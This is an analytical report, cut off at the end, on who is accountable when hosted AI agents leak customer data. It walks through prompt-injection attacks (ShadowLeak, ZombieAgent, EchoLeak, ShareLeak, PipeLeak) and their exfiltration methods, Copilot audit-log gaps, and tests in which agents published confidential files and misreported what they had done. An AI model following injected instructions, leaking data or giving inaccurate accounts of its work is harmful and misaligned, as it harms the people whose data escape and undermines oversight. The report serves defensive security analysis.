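# Who is accountable when an AI agent leaks data from a vendor's servers that the customer cannot observe

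## What a hosted AI agent does and what its customer can see

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing which tools to use as it goes. It may search a mailbox, open a web page or update a database. Many businesses buy agents as a service and connect them to their own mail, files and customer records. Such an agent runs on servers that its vendor owns or rents, and is called a hosted agent. The organisation that buys it is the customer. If the agent sends data to the wrong place, the people whose data leaked usually turn to the customer, but the vendor holds most of the evidence.

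In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, divides an agent into an interface, one or more language models, memory, tools, and support services such as credential management. An organisation can run all of these on its own machines, buy all of them from another company, or mix the two. OpenAI, for instance, has separate "Work Local" and "Work Cloud" permissions for ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. This report is about the cloud version.

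### One task, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop uses a hosted agent, and an employee asks it when a shopper's late table will arrive. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives a similar job as an example, in which the agent takes the details from a connected email account and looks them up on a public tracking page.

The request goes from the employee's computer to the vendor's servers, and it is the easiest part of the task to see. The employee has the conversation on screen. In accounts that an employer manages, the administrator may also be able to export and audit the data, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*.

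Next the agent needs the email with the tracking number. It reaches the mailbox through a connector, a link that lets the agent read or change data in another service. When the employee set up the connector, the mail provider issued an access token, a digital credential that lets software enter an account without a password. The vendor now holds that token, so the search runs between the vendor's servers and the mail provider's without involving the employee's computer. Both companies can record the search.

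The vendor's software then combines the employee's question with the text of the email and sends both to the language model. OpenAI supplies both the agent and the model. Another vendor might send the text to a separate model provider, and either company might rent its machines from a cloud host. A question about a table could then involve five parties: the shopper whom the data describe, the shop, the agent vendor, the model provider and the cloud host. The shop may have a contract with only one of the others.

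To open the courier's tracking page, the model produces text that names a tool, the browser, and supplies the page's address. The vendor's software carries out this "tool call", and the browser also runs on the vendor's side. As MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains, the work continues even if the user switches the computer off. The web request, which contains the tracking number, therefore goes from the vendor's server to the courier's without crossing the shop's network. The vendor and the courier can both log the request, but a firewall at the shop or monitoring software on the employee's laptop cannot.

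The request in this example is harmless, but it already discloses information to an outside party. The AEPD treats an agent's calls to internet services as partial outputs. These calls go to someone other than the user and can contain personal data, and both the user and the organisation responsible for the data may be unaware of them. A service-side leak occurs when data escape in such a request directly from the vendor's servers. In a client-side leak, the data leave through the user's own device or browser, where the customer has a chance to catch them.

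### What the vendor's logs give the customer

How much of the task the shop can reconstruct depends on what the vendor exports, and OpenAI has changed what it exports. Its earlier product, ChatGPT agent, worked on a hosted "virtual computer" instead of the user's machine, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Business customers who exported their logs got the conversations but not the individual actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists use of the virtual computer, requests to connected apps and the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) as missing from the logs.

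OpenAI has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work, and its current log service covers much more. Elastic, which sells log-search software, describes eight types of log that ChatGPT Enterprise customers can download. One covers connectors and records the app, the user, the conversation, the request and any results returned. Another covers workspace agents, which teams can share and run in the cloud on a schedule, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. It records each agent's runs, memory use and connector calls.

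With these logs the shop could establish that the agent searched the mailbox and what it found there. Tracing how the data left would be harder. The conversation log covers the tools and citations that the assistant used, but none of Elastic's eight descriptions mentions a record of every web address that the cloud browser requests. In a service-side leak, one of those requests may have carried the data out.

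According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the service is available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a firm on the Business plan can use the cloud browser but can't get these logs. The service keeps data for 30 days, and a customer that wants a longer record has to download everything continuously. A customer that hasn't done this and learns of a leak two months later can no longer download the records. OpenAI also keeps internal logs for audit and security. With ChatGPT agent, authorised OpenAI staff could open a customer's content, including screenshots of the remote browser, to investigate a security incident.

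In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece from October 2026, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh says one advantage of agents is that, unlike employees, they have no privacy rights, so a company is generally free to monitor whatever they do. With a hosted agent, however, the company can monitor only what the vendor logs.

### How data get out

Data can leave a hosted agent because someone planted instructions for the agent, because the agent misjudged what it could share, or because a thief took what the vendor stores. The customer is more likely to notice some of these than others.

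Planted instructions are known as prompt injection. The model receives the employee's request and the content it reads as one body of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the parts it should not. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent finds a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. OpenAI's defences for ChatGPT agent included asking the user to confirm high-impact actions and monitoring for injected instructions, but the company conceded that these did not remove all risk. ShadowLeak, an attack on another OpenAI agent, used hidden instructions to send data out from OpenAI's servers.

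An AI agent can leak data through misjudgement, without any attacker. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (30 November 2026) describes a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company. Cyberhaven built a simulated company and told agents running on five different models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents had access to internal documents, including customer data and board papers, and the sensitive documents carried confidentiality labels. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 57 of 60 runs and exposed entire confidential files in 16 of them. The other two models did so in 30 of 40 runs. The agents often identified the material as confidential and published it anyway.

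When an agent asked for permission, the simulated user told it to use its own judgement, which is close to a yes. That reply can have contributed to the high rate in at most 33 of the 87 cases, because in the other 54 the agent published before the user had replied. In 69 cases the agent had never raised the relevant material with the user, and an approval step gives little protection if the agent decides what to submit.

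The 87 per cent figure is still not an estimate of how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Cyberhaven tested only one task in one simulated company, and the task was to publish something. Software classified the outcomes, and people checked only 29 runs. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's exact classification in 26. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest, since it launched its Agentic Data Security product on 5 November, less than four weeks before the report (Cyberhaven, 2026). The test did not include that product.

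*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of failure. The study was done for the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, government bodies with no product to promote. It tested three agents on 12 routine jobs, such as preparing a new employee's first week or handling a refund, without anyone attacking them. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Failures included mishandling passwords and other secrets, writing to the wrong audience, breaking explicit company rules, collecting more data than the job required, and accessing records outside the job's scope.

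Baek and colleagues judged each run by the agent's whole sequence of actions. For instance, they checked whether an email contained a password by looking at the input to the email tool rather than the agent's summary of its work. Agents often completed the task but mishandled data in the process, and in some runs the agent's account of its actions did not match what it had done. A customer who sees only the conversation could therefore read that the job was done well and miss the leak.

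Agents have also leaked data outside the laboratory. Developers often ask a coding agent to submit their changes for review with screenshots attached. Glow, a company that sells security for AI on user devices, found that this had put over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations in public view on the code-sharing site GitHub (*PixelLeak*). Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the images included billing records. Outsiders could find this leak because the images were public, but data that an agent sends to a private address leave no such public trace.

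A thief can steal data from the vendor regardless of how the agent behaves. A hosted agent needs standing access to other services, and the vendor stores the credentials. According to MacStories, when OpenAI let users sign in to websites through the cloud browser, it sent passwords straight to that browser without exposing them to the model. This keeps the model from leaking a password but protects less against a thief, because the signed-in session stays on the remote machine. Notebookcheck points out that a stolen session cookie can open an account without the password or the second factor. Someone who steals a cookie or an access token can use it from their own computer. The agent's logs would then show nothing unusual, and the mail provider or other service the thief entered might have the best evidence.

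### Four meanings of "accountable"

Being accountable for such a leak can mean any of four things: having to answer to the people affected, having to answer to a regulator, having to pay under the contract, or being able to explain what happened. Different companies may be accountable in different senses.

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the furniture shop's agent send the names and addresses of 400 shoppers to a stranger's website. The shoppers gave their details to the shop, and most have never heard of the vendor, so they will expect the shop to tell them what happened and put it right.

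A regulator would probably start with the shop as well. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the shop is the controller because it decides why and how to process the shoppers' data. The vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD compares it to a travel agency that a company hires to book its trips. If the vendor uses a separate model provider for part of that work, the model provider is a sub-processor. Processors have their own duties, so the regulator may question the vendor too.

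Contracts largely determine who pays. Hengesbaugh says the deciding factors include liability limits, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) and negligence claims, which may depend on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Suppose notices, legal advice and compensation cost the shop €60,000, and a liability cap limits its recovery from the vendor to one year's fees, €12,000. If the cap holds, the shop bears €48,000 of the loss, even if the vendor's safeguards were at fault.

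To explain the leak, the shop can find the malicious email in its own mailbox and, if it downloaded the logs in time, the agent's mailbox searches. But apart from the stranger, only the vendor could have recorded the request that carried the addresses out, and only the vendor can check whether the same thing happened on other days or to other customers. The AEPD expects the controller, here the shop, to document how the data flow and to identify the third parties behind every system involved, even though the shop cannot observe the middle of the route.

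## ShadowLeak: data sent out from OpenAI's own servers

In 2025 researchers at Radware, a security company, used a single email to make one of OpenAI's agents send personal data to an outside address. The flaw, which they named ShadowLeak, caused a service-side leak, meaning that the data left from OpenAI's own cloud.

The agent was Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It spends 5 to 30 minutes reading websites and documents on a topic and writes a report that cites its sources. Users could connect it to Gmail and have it research their email as well as the web.

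### The path of the data

Radware's *ShadowLeak*, by Zvika Babo, Gabi Nakibly and Maor Uziel, describes the attack, which involves two emails in the mailbox. One is a genuine message from the HR department with an employee's name and home address. The other comes from the attacker and looks like routine office business, but contains instructions that a person can't see, for instance in white text on a white background.

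The user asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent reads both messages through the Gmail connector and treats the hidden instructions as part of the job. It adds the employee's details to a web address that belongs to the attacker and opens it. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker can read the details in the log. The user never opens the attacker's email or clicks on anything, and nothing on the screen shows that a request went out.

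OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first versions of the attack. The agent refused to send the data out when given a plain instruction, and also when the researchers presented the instruction as the user's own request. Later versions worked some of the time. The final one worked in every repeated test, although Radware does not say how many tests it ran.

The researchers had tuned that email against this particular agent, and the user's request suited the attack well. The result shows that a patient attacker could reliably defeat the safeguards, but not how often an ordinary attacker would have succeeded. It was a demonstration, not a known theft. Radware sells protection against such attacks, and it uses its report to invite readers to join the trial of a product for securing agents. But OpenAI confirmed that it had received the report and fixed the flaw, so there is little reason to doubt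 the basic finding.

Radware tested the attack only with Gmail. It expects the same method to work through any connector that brings in text from outsiders, such as shared files, calendar invitations or Microsoft Teams messages.

### What the customer's security tools could see

A week before Radware contacted OpenAI, other researchers published EchoLeak, a client-side data leak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As the security company Zenity explains, the attackers' instructions made Copilot put sensitive content into the address of an image. When the user's software displayed Copilot's answer, it automatically requested the image and sent the data with the request.

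Such a request starts on the employee's device and usually crosses the employer's network. A secure web gateway, which filters a company's outgoing web traffic, can log or block it. Monitoring software on the device can record it, and a browser policy can stop the image from loading.

These tools can still miss a client-side leak. EchoLeak used a trusted Microsoft domain to get past Copilot's own restrictions. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described a later Copilot attack in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) and warned that address filters may not detect a malicious link on a Microsoft domain. But if the customer keeps records of its web traffic, an investigator who later learns which address the attacker used can search those records for it.

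With ShadowLeak, the gateway could log that the employee was using ChatGPT, and Gmail could log that OpenAI's connector had read the mailbox, but the employee had authorised both. The request to the attacker never reached the customer's gateway, laptop or browser. Nakibly and Babo said this made such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a business customer, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

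The customer's best chance of preventing the leak was to catch the email on arrival. Radware recommends using a mail filter to remove invisible text before an agent reads it, though it considers this much less effective against manipulated agents. If the shop from the earlier example later found such an email in its mailbox, it would know that someone had tried to steal data, but not whether the agent had followed the email's instructions.

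Radware's preferred defence is to monitor the agent continuously and block any action that departs from what the user asked for. For a hosted agent, that requires access to each action before it happens. OpenAI had that access for Deep Research's browser, and a customer would have needed OpenAI to provide it.

OpenAI already restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could display images, which limits client-side leaks, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open by itself.

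### Who could tell customers whether anyone had used the flaw

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies. The next day, Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, but Radware wrote "No communication to us" beside that entry in its timeline. On 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

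Deep Research therefore remained vulnerable for about seven weeks after the report, and the public learned of the flaw about six weeks after the fix. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, to avoid giving attackers a working method. Because of this secrecy, customers who might have disconnected Gmail in June had no public warning.

Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT Deep Research zero-click vulnerability fixed by OpenAI* (2025) says OpenAI fixed it "before anyone detected real-world abuse". Neither statement is strong evidence that no one exploited it, because Radware could not see other customers' sessions and said the attack left those customers almost nothing to detect.

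OpenAI was better placed to answer. If it had kept records of the agent's web requests, it could have looked for addresses that came from a user's emails, checked what data they contained, and warned the customers affected. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI confirmed the report had come through its bug bounty programme, said it was continually improving its safeguards, and welcomed the research. It did not say whether it had searched for earlier attacks or what it had found.

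A customer could search its own mailboxes for emails with hidden instructions and compare their dates with employees' use of Deep Research. This might identify suspicious cases, but the customer would still need OpenAI to confirm whether data had left. Without that confirmation, it might never learn that it had a breach to report, regardless of the legal deadline.

### Limits on outgoing addresses

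OpenAI first stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Radware soon got around this restriction with an attack called ZombieAgent, which did not require ChatGPT to alter any address. The researchers supplied complete addresses in advance, and the agent revealed data one character at a time by opening some of them and not others. Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, the same month it published ShadowLeak, and OpenAI patched the ZombieAgent vulnerability in mid-December.

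Like ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent leaked data from OpenAI's servers, but it could last longer. Radware (2026) found that an attacker could plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that one email could cause leaks each time the person used the agent. The memory feature is on by default, according to Radware.

A Radware vice president said in the company's press release that attackers were "already exploiting" customers' inability to see what agents do in the cloud. This claim is poor evidence of real attacks, because the release gives no example and its legal notice lists the claim among the company's "forward-looking statements", which may turn out to be wrong.

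OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a stricter limit. An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address. The index finds public pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in it is unlikely to contain one user's private data. If the address is not in the index, the agent must either try another website or warn the user and get approval. The address in the ShadowLeak demonstration, which contained an employee's personal details, should have failed this check.

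OpenAI says it did not simply approve a list of well-known websites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which users might learn to click through. OpenAI promises only that the check will prevent quiet leaks through the addresses an agent fetches, so the promise does not cover data that an agent sends in an email.

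Customers who will give up some features can restrict the agent further. In February 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live browsing requests leave OpenAI's network, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode. OpenAI offered it first to enterprise, education and healthcare customers, and extended it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June. In *OpenAI Help*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) approved of blocking the last step of a theft. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, but concedes in its announcement that the industry has not fully addressed some of the risks of network access.

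Lockdown Mode leaves some decisions, and so perhaps some of the blame, with the customer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting does not automatically disable every connected app in employer-managed workspaces. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write data anywhere a malicious outsider might see it, and does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every leak. If data escaped through an app the administrator had left on, OpenAI could point to that choice.

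### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

In April 2026 Capsule Security published similar attacks on agents from two other vendors. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that each attack began with a form that an outsider could fill in and ended with an email.

The first attack, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents. An attacker typed instructions into a field such as "comments" on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent read the form and followed the instructions, collecting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailing them out. In the researchers' tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the agent from sending the data.

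The second, PipeLeak, affected Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. The attacker submitted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to review the enquiry, the agent retrieved customer records and emailed them to the attacker. A single submission could expose many records, not only the one the employee had asked about.

Limiting which web addresses the agent could reach would not have stopped either attack, because the data left by email. But email may leave the customer with better evidence. If an agent sends a message from the customer's mail account, the customer's mail log should show when it was sent and who received it.

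Microsoft said more than OpenAI had about whether anyone had exploited its flaw. Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. A week later Microsoft published *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's advisory data, which list the flaw as "Not Exploited" but don't show what Microsoft checked to reach that conclusion.

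Some later accounts of ShareLeak went further than the evidence. AI-generated text in *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, says that the flaws "were exploited in practice". CSO Online describes only researchers' tests, and Microsoft's status contradicts the claim for Copilot Studio. Claw Times reported that Microsoft's patch had not fully prevented leaks, but CSO Online says only that data got past Microsoft's safety mechanisms, not that this happened after the patch.

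Customers also have to take the vendor's word that a fix works. CSO Online reports that Microsoft made the ShareLeak fix internally and customers did not have to do anything. When researchers found an earlier problem in Copilot Studio in 2025, Microsoft did not tell them how it had fixed it. They concluded from their own tests, in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognised their malicious text. Such a filter might not stop the same attack if it were worded differently.

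Salesforce initially placed more of the responsibility on its customers. It accepted that the prompt injection was real but called the way data left "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the default settings were unsafe. Salesforce later said that it had fixed the specific scenario and, according to Claw Times, turned on human confirmation by default for emails that agents send. This weakens its first argument, because the new default presumably protects mostly customers who had never changed the old one. When Capsule published its findings, Salesforce had not released a public advisory or CVE entry for PipeLeak, so a customer that missed the news coverage might not have known to check its records.

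Researchers found similar attacks on Agentforce before and after PipeLeak. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Noma researchers could extract data by putting instructions in the same type of form. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removes unapproved web addresses from an agent's output. PromptArmor explains that this prevents the user's browser from making the request that would leak the data. But in September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, which got past this control by hiding data in DNS lookups, the queries that computers make to find a website's server. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce in June and that Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

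On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through prompt injection, none of which required the victim to click on anything.

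## Microsoft 365 Copilot: gaps in the log the customer relies on

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats, most of which are already on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft can therefore record which files Copilot opened to answer a question, and it gives customers much of this record through Purview, its compliance tools. A Copilot customer should be better able to investigate a leak than the Deep Research customers whom ShadowLeak exposed. Three faults in 2025 and early 2026 tested how far customers could rely on Microsoft's records and statements.

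### EchoLeak and the statement that no customer was affected

Aim Security, an AI security start-up, disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 11 June 2025. An attacker could email an employee about an everyday subject, such as staff onboarding, and include instructions for Copilot in the text. The employee did not have to open the email, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot about that subject and Copilot found the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that the attack could expose earlier chats, files and Teams messages, and that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented it.

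Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the repair before Aim published. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to work out which of its teams should handle a new kind of attack.

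Microsoft said that Aim's report had let it deal with the issue "before our customers were impacted". Its advisory rated the flaw critical but listed it as not yet exploited, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The statement did not explain how Microsoft knew that no customers had been affected. Microsoft may have searched its logs and found no signs of an attack, or it may just not have received any reports of one. As with ShadowLeak, a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no attack had occurred.

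Aim's statements don't establish whether any customers were affected. Ravia writes that Aim is "not aware of any customers being impacted" and that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", so the stronger claim comes from Microsoft. Gruss was more careful, telling Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer.

Microsoft was well placed to look for EchoLeak attacks because they sent data out through a Microsoft domain. Its servers would have handled the request and could have logged it, while the customer's web gateway might have shown only ordinary traffic to Microsoft. Searching mailboxes for the original email would also have been hard, because Aim had written it as if to a colleague and never mentioned AI. The email could also make Copilot leave it out of the sources shown to the employee.

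Copilot's audit log is supposed to list the emails Copilot reads, so it might have helped. But Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with the more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). With 180 days of records, a customer that started looking the day Aim published could have gone back only to mid-December 2024. The five months of secrecy before the fix covered most of that period.

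Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything about EchoLeak, and it has since used similar wording for other Copilot flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* contain the same standard text: Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, users have no action to take, and the notice is there for transparency. Customers have nothing to install for the repair, but a customer that holds other people's data may still need to find out whether any of it left, and the standard text doesn't help with that.

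### The audit entries that left out the file

Two months after EchoLeak, customers learned that the audit log had been incomplete. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, Microsoft should create an entry that names the file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, noticed that this did not always happen. He then found that he could cause the gap by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. This worked on any file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

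Korman described the resulting log as empty. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an article from the publisher of a guide for administrators, reports more specifically that the audit event did not capture the file's name. Suppose a salesperson at the furniture shop is about to join a competitor and asks Copilot to summarise the customer list without linking to it. The shop could see that the salesperson had used Copilot that afternoon, but a search for everyone who had opened the customer list would miss the salesperson.

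Korman first came across the problem by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that used the log, so requests from employees who did not know the trick had probably left gaps too.

Korman says the problem lasted at least a year, because Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year before he did. After Korman's report, Copilot's behaviour began to change by 10 July, and Microsoft gave 17 August as the date for the full fix. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request and found that the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. This was a single test of the simplest case, but it supports Microsoft's claim to have closed the gap.

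The fix did not fill in the old log entries, and Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem. It had earlier told him that it would not publish a CVE entry because it issues these entries when customers need to act, and it would update Copilot for them. But EchoLeak had received an entry in June even though customers had nothing to do. When Korman pointed to Microsoft's written policy, the company gave a second reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". Korman concedes that this reason is consistent with the policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong.

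This account of the exchanges comes from Korman, but he quotes Microsoft's replies, and Microsoft accepted and fixed the flaw. His objection is strong. A severity rating helps a customer decide how urgently to deal with a flaw, but the customer also needs to know if a year of its records may be incomplete, because it might have relied on them in a lawsuit or to show that it complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

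Customers might have been able to fill part of the gap, but they would have had no reason to try unless they knew about it. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations in the user's mailbox for compliance searches, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros decoded Copilot's full responses from there. An investigator could look for a summary of the customer list with no matching file in the audit log. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the problem, because it reveals only later changes to its entries, and Microsoft's software had never written the file's name.

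### The confidentiality rule that Copilot ignored

The third fault affected customers who had barred Copilot from using certain emails. A company can attach a "Confidential" label to an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

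That article says customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft later gave the same date for the start of the fault, but The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that it was unclear whether the rule stopped working that day or users first complained then. If 21 January was the date of the first complaint, the fault began earlier.

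Microsoft alerted administrators on 3 February under the reference CW1226324. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which barely indicates that a security control had failed. Microsoft found the error and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem. Few people noticed the alert until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported on it two weeks later. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some affected users, and the next day the fix had still not reached every customer.

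An expert who writes for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros learned of the fault from a reader's comment, although Microsoft's alert showed that it had affected his own organisation. By the time he tested the rule, the fix had arrived and Copilot correctly refused to disclose a confidential message.

Microsoft had not said how many customers were affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*. Microsoft also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation. It later said the fault involved emails that users had written themselves and gave nobody access to information they weren't already allowed to see. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in the affected folders, including messages from other people.

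Microsoft's point about access is fair, and there is no evidence that an outsider obtained anything. But the DLP rule serves a different purpose from access controls. A law firm might let a lawyer read a client's email and still forbid Copilot to process it. Microsoft said its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", but this can be true of the DLP rule only in the sense that the rule was still in the settings.

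A law firm that had never created the rule would have seen the same summaries, but it would have had little ground for complaint because Copilot would have been working as designed. A firm that had labelled its emails and created the rule had done what Microsoft asked. When Salesforce called PipeLeak "configuration-specific", it could point to an approval step that customers had not required, but Microsoft could not point to a similar omission by the second firm. With EchoLeak, the customer's configuration made no difference, since no setting would have helped.

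To prove that it had configured Copilot correctly, the second firm would need dated records of its labels and its rule, as well as evidence that Microsoft's code had failed. CW1226324 provided that evidence. Without it, the firm might have assumed that its own administrator had made a mistake.

The firm could also try to find out which emails Copilot had used. Copilot's audit entries are supposed to include the label of each item it reads, so an investigator could search the entries from 21 January onward for confidential emails. Under the standard 180-day retention, the entries for that first day would have expired around 20 July. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called on Microsoft to publish a report explaining whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a later change. Customers need to know this to decide how far back to search.

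### What Microsoft's audit tools record in late 2026

Microsoft now logs Copilot use automatically for customers who have auditing switched on. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry lists the user, the time, the application, and every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed. It also shows whether Copilot read, created or changed each item, and whether a policy blocked access. For agents, the entry includes the agent's name and version. It also names the model and its provider, which could help a customer work out which companies handled its data.

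One log field shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in an item that Copilot read. This would be useful for spotting known attacks, but less useful for an attack like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's injection filters.

The audit entry identifies the employee's prompt and Copilot's reply by number but does not contain their text. Purview can display the text separately, but *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes cases in which an administrator sees the user, the time and the files but not the prompt. Purview may never have received the text, or the administrator may lack permission to read it. A customer would benefit from checking that the text of a harmless test prompt appears in Purview before it has a leak to investigate.

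Customers can set how long Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft is separating these settings from the ones for Teams and extending them to Copilot's memory. Records of an assistant's memory could matter in an investigation, since Radware's ZombieAgent attack hid its instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

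Microsoft (2025) also announced that from late October 2025 it would start logging, by default, when an administrator deploys or updates a Copilot agent or changes its settings. According to Topedia, the entries include the administrator's ID. After a leak, these entries could help a customer show how it had set up an agent and who had changed it.

In May 2026, Microsoft launched Agent 365, a service for managing and monitoring agents that act more independently. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by November, according to Microsoft (2026). Customers can audit an agent much as they would an employee, and Microsoft says the records cover the agent's interactions with people, tools and other agents. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, logs agents' sign-ins separately.

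Records of tool use could fill one of the largest gaps for customers. *Observability integration for Copilot Studio* includes a sample entry for an agent that looked up the weather. The entry contains the tool's name and the exact inputs the agent gave it, "Seattle, WA" and the units of measurement. If Microsoft logs an email tool in the same detail, the entry should show who received a message and what it contained. A customer could then trace a leak like ShareLeak, in which the Copilot Studio agent emailed out personal data.

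Which of these records a customer gets depends partly on what it pays for. Microsoft includes the basic Copilot log in its standard audit service but offers its observability and insider-risk tools for agents only to customers with Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscriptions. It charges extra for each log record from other companies' AI applications and collects none until the customer turns on billing. A firm that uses both Copilot and ChatGPT could therefore have Purview records only for Copilot. Availability also varies for now. Hoitingh (2026) reported on 1 December in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* that many Purview features previously in preview were now available or still rolling out to customers.

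## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: customer access tokens stolen from AI vendors

An attacker can steal a customer's data through an AI vendor without deceiving the agent, by copying access tokens the vendor stores. Thieves took tokens from two AI vendors, Salesloft in 2025 and Context.ai in early 2026, and used them to enter other companies' accounts. These were real thefts, whereas ShadowLeak and EchoLeak were demonstrations by researchers. The thefts also left victims more evidence, because the thieves had to go through services that kept their own logs.

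### From Salesloft's GitHub account to its customers' records

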